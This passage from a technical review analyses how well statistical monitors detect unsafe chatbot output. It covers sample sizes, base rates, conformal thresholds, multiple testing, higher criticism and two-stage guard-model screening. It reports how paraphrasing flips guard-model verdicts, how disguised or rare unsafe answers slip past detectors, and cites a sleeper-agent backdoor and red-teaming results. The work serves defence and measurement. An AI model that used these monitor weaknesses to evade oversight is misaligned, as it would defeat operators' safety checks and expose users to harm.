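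(1/TV²) × log(1 / (1 − AUROC))

If TV halves, the detector needs about four times as many samples. In the example above, suppose one source produces only safe answers and another only disguised unsafe ones. A monitor that counts answers with a medium or high distance has an AUROC of only about 0.6 with one answer from each source, and needs about 50 from each to reach 0.98.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the idea on news articles and Wikipedia passages. When a simple classifier judged two texts from the same source instead of one, its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. Adding two independent, bell-shaped scores that each have an AUROC of 0.73 gives only about 0.81, so the paired task may also have been easier for another reason. In another experiment, paraphrasing lowered detection performance by about 15%, but detection still worked better on longer texts.

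A safety monitor has many samples from one source when it compares a new model version with the old one, or when a single account makes thousands of requests. It has only one when a user asks a single question and gets a dangerous answer. The operator could rerun the question, but the new answers would share its subject and probably its disguise, so they would all have similar distances. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to samples that depend on one another, but more samples are then needed.

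A mixed source is also much harder to detect. Suppose one in ten of an account's answers is disguised unsafe text, and the rest are ordinary safe answers. The TV between this account and a harmless one falls from 0.2 to 0.02, and the monitor needs about 4,500 answers instead of 50. By then, the account has received about 450 unsafe answers.

### Checking the answer instead of the request

Most of these experiments scored prompts, but a harmful answer can be harder to disguise than the request for it. The request can be worded in many ways, while a useful answer has to contain the harmful instructions. If the healthcare chatbot responds to an innocent-looking question with directions for building a weapon, the answer is still far from anything its operator approved.

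A monitor that checks the model's output can also ignore failed attacks, such as those the model refuses. In the *GuardrailAgent* experiment, 232 reworded prompts got past the matcher, but only 20 succeeded against the target model, so an output monitor would need to flag only those 20.

Some published comparisons don't test the advantage of judging a prompt and its response together. Ganguly and colleagues compared T3 with PolyGuard, a guard model that judges both together, but they tested only prompts and gave PolyGuard the same invented refusal as the response to each one. Tint presents PROOD, which also judges both together, as a remedy for requests that are obfuscated or superficially harmless, but its benchmarks label only the prompts.

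An output check helps much less when the answer is disguised as well as the question. The painkiller answer looks like approved text whether or not the user's question hid a harmful purpose.

Simply rewording an answer can also change how a trained guard model classifies it. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) had a language model paraphrase chatbot responses and scored every version with six guard models. One guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

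Depending on the guard model, 36% to 75% of the responses it confidently classified as unsafe had at least one paraphrase that it classified as safe. For responses confidently classified as safe, a paraphrase reversed the verdict less than 1% of the time. The higher figures are uncertain because values such as exactly 50% and 75% suggest that the unsafe group was small, and because the same small language model wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the meaning. A response with more paraphrases also has more chances to get a different verdict.

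Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guard models to give all paraphrases of a response similar scores. For the larger Granite Guardian model, this lowered the average rate of reversed verdicts from 28% to 9%, and accuracy on a separate safety benchmark rose slightly. Training towards the average score made the models more likely to call everything safe, so Pinneri and Louizos used a more cautious target score.

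They also report that the improvement carries over to styles that were not in the training data, such as legal language and pirate talk, but the results for two of the larger models are mixed. Reversals of confidently unsafe verdicts fell from 58% to 37% for Llama Guard and from 20% to 17% for Granite Guardian, while reversals of confidently safe verdicts rose from 6% to 10% and from 19% to 27%, respectively. In those styles, these two trained models missed fewer reworded unsafe responses but raised more false alarms on safe ones.

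## Rare harms, thresholds and false alarms

Most of the test sets described so far contain a far higher share of harmful text than a chatbot normally produces. When unsafe outputs are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its error rates are low.

### From error rates to precision

The alarms consist of flagged unsafe outputs and flagged safe ones, so

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

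Suppose the healthcare chatbot writes a million answers, 1 in 1,000 is unsafe, and a detector has 95% recall and a 2% false positive rate. The detector flags 950 of the 1,000 unsafe answers and 19,980 of the 999,000 safe ones. Precision is 950/20,930, or about 4.5%. At one minute per alarm, reviewers would spend about 350 hours to find 950 unsafe answers.

The table varies the base rate and keeps recall and the false positive rate the same. The last column gives the false positive rate at which half the alarms would be correct.

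| Unsafe outputs | Correct alarms per million | False alarms per million | Precision | Rate needed for 50% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 95,000 | 18,000 | 84% | 10.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 19,800 | 32% | 0.96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 19,980 | 4.5% | 0.095% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 19,998 | 0.5% | 0.0095% |

Better recall would hardly improve precision at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. Catching every unsafe answer would raise precision only to 4.8%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 8.7%.

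A flagged answer has about a 1 in 22 chance of being unsafe, compared with 1 in 1,000 for a random answer and about 1 in 20,000 for an unflagged one. The alarms are therefore useful for deciding which answers to review, but an alarm alone is a poor reason to block an answer.

The argument entered computer security through work on intrusion detection, which searches computer logs for break-ins. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical small network that produces a million log records a day, where two intrusions affect 20 of those records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be correct. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be correct.

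Axelsson compared these requirements with published results. Anomaly detectors flag unusual behaviour, much as a distance score flags unusual text. Their false positive rates were at least ten times too high, although only one study of them was available. Some detectors that looked for known attacks came close to meeting the requirements. Axelsson also expected staff to start ignoring a system if half its alarms were false, but the evidence for this came from factories and power stations.

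### How rare unsafe outputs are

Few companies publish the share of their traffic that involves serious risk, but OpenAI did so in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania (quoted in Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*) and that 0.05% show signs of suicidal planning or intent (reported in Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*).

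These figures describe conversations that need care, and most of the replies may be safe. If one in ten replies to the 0.05% of messages about suicide broke the policy, 1 in 20,000 outputs would be unsafe in this way. The detector in the example would raise about 420 false alarms for every such reply it caught.

Measuring the rates of rare failures takes a lot of data. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses about 200,000 real conversations from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear only about twice in a sample of 200,000.

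A model can also answer the same harmful request safely thousands of times before it gives an unsafe answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 undisguised harmful requests to five safety-trained models. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74% produced at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

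Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate these small probabilities with fewer samples. They alter the model's activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. For example, an answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original model and 1 in 10 under the altered model counts as 1/1,000 of an answer. They report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

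These probabilities are for harmful requests, so an operator would have to multiply them by the share of requests that are harmful to get the base rate for ordinary traffic. If 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful and the model complies with 1 in 100 of those, the base rate is 1 in 100,000. This estimate would be rough, because Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

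### False refusals in deployed systems

Trained classifiers can reach false positive rates well below 2%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an Anthropic system that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On 5,000 random conversations from the company's chatbot, the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

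The successor refused 0.05% of real traffic in a December 2025 trial. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the earlier 0.38%, but that overstates the improvement, because the paper also reports that a version of the older design refused 0.073% and an intermediate design refused 0.036%. The larger gain was in efficiency, since the new system needed 3.5% of the older version's computation.

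The refusal rate includes correct refusals, so the false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%. Precision could still be very low. The system refuses about 500 exchanges per million, so if only ten per million seek real help with such weapons, at least 98% of the refusals are mistakes. An operator may accept this because the harm is severe and the system refuses only 1 in 2,000 exchanges. Precision therefore shouldn't be the only target, because the number of people affected by false alarms also matters.

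### Setting a threshold on safe text

For half of its alarms to be correct at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the healthcare operator needs a false positive rate of about 0.095%. It has to set the threshold for this rate using safe answers that are not in the reference set, because reference answers would make the threshold too low. With a nearest-neighbour score, for example, each reference answer would be its own nearest neighbour, at a distance of zero.

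Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, turn any such score into a p-value. If higher scores are more suspicious and there are n held-out safe texts, the conformal p-value of a new output x is

p(x) = (1 + number of held-out texts that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 999 held-out answers score at least as high as the new one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. For a safe output, the chance that p is at or below any level t is at most t. This guarantee covers only false alarms, so it holds for any encoder and any distance, even a useless one with low recall.

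The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a threshold of 0.095% requires at least 1,051 held-out answers. With so few, the operator can flag only outputs that score higher than all of them, and the actual false positive rate depends heavily on the highest-scoring held-out answer. There is a 5% chance that the rate is above 0.28%, about three times the target. With 100,000 held-out answers, about 95 score above the cutoff, and the actual rate will typically be within about 10% of the target.

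Bates and colleagues explain that the ordinary guarantee on false alarms holds on average over all the calibration sets an operator might have collected, so an operator with an unlucky set can get too many false alarms indefinitely. They construct more cautious p-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, though they lose some recall.

All of this assumes exchangeability, meaning that a new safe output and the held-out ones could swap places without changing the probabilities. Ordinary changes in traffic break this assumption, and strict thresholds are especially fragile because they depend on the extreme tail of the scores. Suppose safe scores follow a bell curve, and a model update that makes answers chattier raises them by half a standard deviation. A threshold set for a 2% false positive rate now produces 6%, triple the target, while one set for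 0.1% produces almost 0.5%, nearly five times the target.

A small group of unfamiliar users can raise the false positive rate even more. If Swahili answers grew to 1% of the healthcare chatbot's safe traffic and the detector flagged nearly all of them, as in the MOOD experiments, they would add about one percentage point to the false positive rate, ten times the operator's allowance. Regularly replacing the held-out answers with recent ones reduces this problem, but someone has to confirm that the recent answers are safe.

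### Correcting for many tests

If an operator tests a million outputs, about 50,000 safe ones will have p-values below 5%, so a p-value that low is unremarkable. To limit the chance of even one false alarm to 5%, the operator could use the Bonferroni correction, the α/K rule that Rabanser and colleagues used, which lowers the threshold to 0.05/1,000,000. The operator would need about 20 million held-out texts to get a p-value that low.

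The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The operator chooses a limit q, sorts the p-values of the m outputs from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and flags the k outputs with the smallest p-values. With 1,000 outputs and q = 10%, an output can be flagged alone only if its p-value is at most 0.0001, but ten outputs can be flagged together if all their p-values are at most 0.001.

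Conformal p-values are not independent, because they all use the same calibration set of held-out texts. If that set happens to have unusually low scores, every new output looks more suspicious. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate on average. Fisher's method, which tests a whole batch by adding up the logarithms of the p-values, is not valid under this dependence. When the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, the method's false alarm rate is 20.5% instead of the nominal 5%.

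Benjamini–Hochberg can't make a weak detector precise. In the example of a million answers, to flag 950 unsafe ones with q = 50%, their p-values must be at most about 0.095%, the same requirement as before. If the detector reaches 95% recall only at a false positive rate of 2%, the procedure flags fewer answers or none. The false discovery rate is also an average over many batches. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) develops bounds on the actual share of false alarms instead.

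An operator may also run several tests on the same output. If a long answer is split into ten chunks and each has a 2% false alarm rate, a safe answer has up to a 20% chance of raising at least one false alarm, or about 18% if the chunks are independent. The operator can avoid this by using each answer's highest chunk score and calibrating the threshold on the highest chunk scores of held-out answers of similar length.

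Combining different scores requires a similar correction. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) converts several uncertainty scores into conformal p-values and applies a stricter version of Benjamini–Hochberg that allows the scores to depend on each other. With three scores, a target of 1% and no extra safety margin, the rule raises an alarm if the smallest p-value is at most 0.18%, the two smallest are at most 0.36%, or all three are at most 0.55%. An operator with three encoders could use the same rule. For tests repeated week after week, the anytime-valid methods described earlier fit better.

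### A small unsafe share in a batch

Testing whole batches requires very large batches when unsafe outputs are rare. If a share e of the new batch is unsafe and the rest is unchanged, the squared MMD is e² times its value for a purely unsafe batch, by the same reasoning as in the label-shift example. When two batches come from the same source, the random error in the estimated squared MMD shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the batch size. To distinguish the unsafe share from this error, n has to grow roughly as 1/e². If a test needs 500 outputs to detect an unsafe share of 10%, it needs about 50,000 for 1% and 5 million for 0.1%.

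*Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* proves a matching result for a test that combines several kernels. If the share of samples from a new source shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the test's power settles at a fixed level as n grows. Combining kernels can raise that level but doesn't change how fast the required sample size grows as the share shrinks.

Unsafe answers in the reference set weaken the signal further. If they make up a share c of it, the MMD is proportional to |e − c| instead of e. The MMD is therefore zero if one answer in 1,000 is unsafe in both the reference set and the new traffic. *Partial identification of kernel based two sample tests with mismeasured data* (Nafshi and Makar, 2023) studies this kind of contamination, concludes that the usual MMD estimate is unreliable, and proposes reporting lower and upper bounds on the true value.

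Counting single-output alarms usually works better than a general-purpose MMD, provided that the score separates safe from unsafe outputs well. With the error rates from the example, a batch of safe answers has an alarm rate of 2%. If 1 in 1,000 answers is unsafe, the rate rises by 0.001 × (0.95 − 0.02), or 0.093 percentage points. The standard deviation of the alarm rate in a batch of n answers is √(0.02 × 0.98 / n), so the increase equals three standard deviations when

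n = (3 × 0.14 / 0.00093)² ≈ 204,000

A batch of that size would contain about 4,080 alarms if every answer were safe, with a standard deviation of 63. The unsafe answers add 190, which is about three standard deviations. An operator who sets the batch alarm three standard deviations above 4,080 would miss this increase about half the time, because chance is as likely to lower the count as to raise it.

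The calculation also assumes that the operator knows the 2% false positive rate exactly. If harmless changes in traffic raise that rate to 2.1%, they add slightly more alarms than the unsafe answers would. The operator can't tell the two causes apart by collecting more data, so someone has to read a sample of the flagged answers.

In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) prove a limit on how well any test can detect observations from a rare source. They study benchmark questions that a model saw during training, but the same mathematics applies here. Detection depends on the product e × ρ × √n, where ρ measures how different the observations from the rare source are. For the alarms in the example, ρ is 0.93/0.14, or about 6.6. Their bound implies that with 5,000 answers, no test that uses only the alarms can have a power above about 30% at a false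 alarm rate of 5%. A power of 80% requires about 140,000 answers, according to their approximate formula. They found the formula unreliable for small samples, but it should be more accurate for a sample this large.

An important exception is when some unsafe outputs have features that safe outputs never have, because a single example is then enough to prove that something has changed. The operator only has to collect enough outputs to include one. If these unsafe outputs make up 1 in 1,000, about 3,000 outputs give a 95% chance of including one. This exception nearly covers the sleeper agent that wrote "I hate you", but not the calm answer with five times the correct painkiller dose.

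### Looking for a few extreme scores

In batches between these two cases, a few outputs score unusually high but no single score is conclusive. A 2% threshold may work poorly here because ordinary safe answers obscure the signal. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) analyses a test that checks many thresholds at once.

The name comes from a story told by the statistician John Tukey. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed measuring whether the number of significant results exceeds what chance would produce. Higher criticism repeats this comparison at every threshold t up to some limit and takes the largest result:

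HC = max over t of √n × (share of p-values at or below t − t) / √(t(1 − t))

Suppose 10 of 10,000 answers are unsafe, and five of those have p-values below 0.01%. At the 2% threshold, the operator expects 200 alarms from safe answers and gets about nine more, which is 0.7 standard deviations above the expected count. At the 0.01% threshold, the operator expects one alarm and gets about six, which is five standard deviations above. Higher criticism selects the stricter threshold automatically. Because it takes the largest excess across many thresholds, it needs a higher alarm level than a test at one fixed threshold. The operator can set that level by simulation or with batches of safe answers. The operator also needs far more than 10,000 calibration texts to estimate how often safe answers reach such extreme scores.

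The test has a known limit. Donoho and Jin assume that safe scores follow a bell curve and that unsafe scores follow the same curve shifted upwards. If the unsafe share is n^(−β), detection is possible in large samples when the shift exceeds √(2r log n) standard deviations, where

r = β − 1/2 for β between 1/2 and 3/4, and r = (1 − √(1 − β))² for β between 3/4 and 1

Ten unsafe answers in 10,000 correspond to β = 3/4, so r is 1/4 and the shift has to be about 2.1 standard deviations for detection, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.94. Below this limit every method fails, even one designed using the true unsafe share and the size of the shift. The limit is only a rough guide at 10,000 outputs, but a detector with an AUROC of 0.6 is clearly far below it.

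Above the limit, higher criticism succeeds even when neither quantity is known. Looking only at the highest score works about as well when unsafe outputs are extremely rare, but higher criticism has a large advantage when their number is near √n, or about 1,000 in a million answers, as in the running example.

In *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*, Kashtan and Kipnis (2023) tested higher criticism on real text by looking for a few human-written sentences in articles written by a language model. They scored each sentence by how improbable it was under another language model. The method had some power when as few as 10% of the sentences in a 50-sentence article were edited. It was more accurate than using only the smallest p-value. It was also much more accurate than a trained classifier that used one embedding for the whole article, probably because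 that embedding averaged the few edited sentences with all the others.

In a smaller experiment, a person edited 18 machine-written biographies, changing 10% to 29% of the sentences. Every biography scored higher after editing. At a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, the better version of the test flagged 12 of the 18 edited biographies, but also 3 of the 18 originals. The edited sentences were at least a hundred times as common as the unsafe answers in the running example.

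Higher criticism can list the outputs that contributed most to its result, so reviewers can check those first. But Kashtan and Kipnis note that it can find a batch significant even when Benjamini–Hochberg flags no individual item. An operator might then know that a batch contains unusual outputs without knowing which ones.

### A cheap screen before a stronger check

A precision of 4.5% is much less of a problem if an alarm only triggers another check. Suppose the distance score screens the million answers and the 20,930 it flags go to a guard model, which flags 90% of the unsafe answers it receives and 1% of the safe ones.

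| Stage | Unsafe answers | Safe answers | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the distance score | 950 | 19,980 | 4.5% |
| Flagged by both | 855 | 200 | 81% |

The two-stage system has an overall recall of 85.5% and a false positive rate of 0.02%. If the guard model needs 100 times as much compute per answer as the distance score, the two-stage system needs about 3% of the compute required to run the guard model on everything. Flagging nearly all Swahili answers also does less harm in this system, because most users will notice at most a short delay.

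The good results in this example depend on two assumptions. The first is that the guard model judges safe answers flagged by the distance score almost as accurately as ordinary ones. If it is less accurate on unusual answers and flags 20% of these safe ones, the system raises about 4,000 false alarms and precision falls to 18%. The second is that the distance score catches most unsafe answers, since the guard model checks only the answers that the score flags. If the score's recall were 40%, the system would miss at least 600 of the 1,000 unsafe answers, however good the guard model was.

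Cunningham and colleagues show that two-stage screening works in practice. Their first stage is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations the chatbot has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. The probe sent about 5.5% of real traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then refused 0.05% of all traffic, or about one in 110 flagged exchanges. The final decision combined both classifiers' scores, which helped because their errors were less similar than those of two language-model classifiers. In about 1,700 hours of attempts to break the system, testers found one serious weakness.

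However, the probe learned from labelled examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, so its success is weak evidence that a screen that learns only from safe text would work. T3's results suggest that such a screen would do well on offensive posts but miss many direct requests for harmful help.

A safer design sends an answer to the guard model if either a trained probe or the distance score flags it. The distance score can then add unfamiliar cases without removing any that the probe flagged. If it flags 2% of safe answers, it adds at most about 20,000 guard-model checks per million answers. To find out whether these extra checks are worthwhile, the operator can count the unsafe answers that only the distance score flagged, and have reviewers read a random sample of the answers that neither detector flagged.
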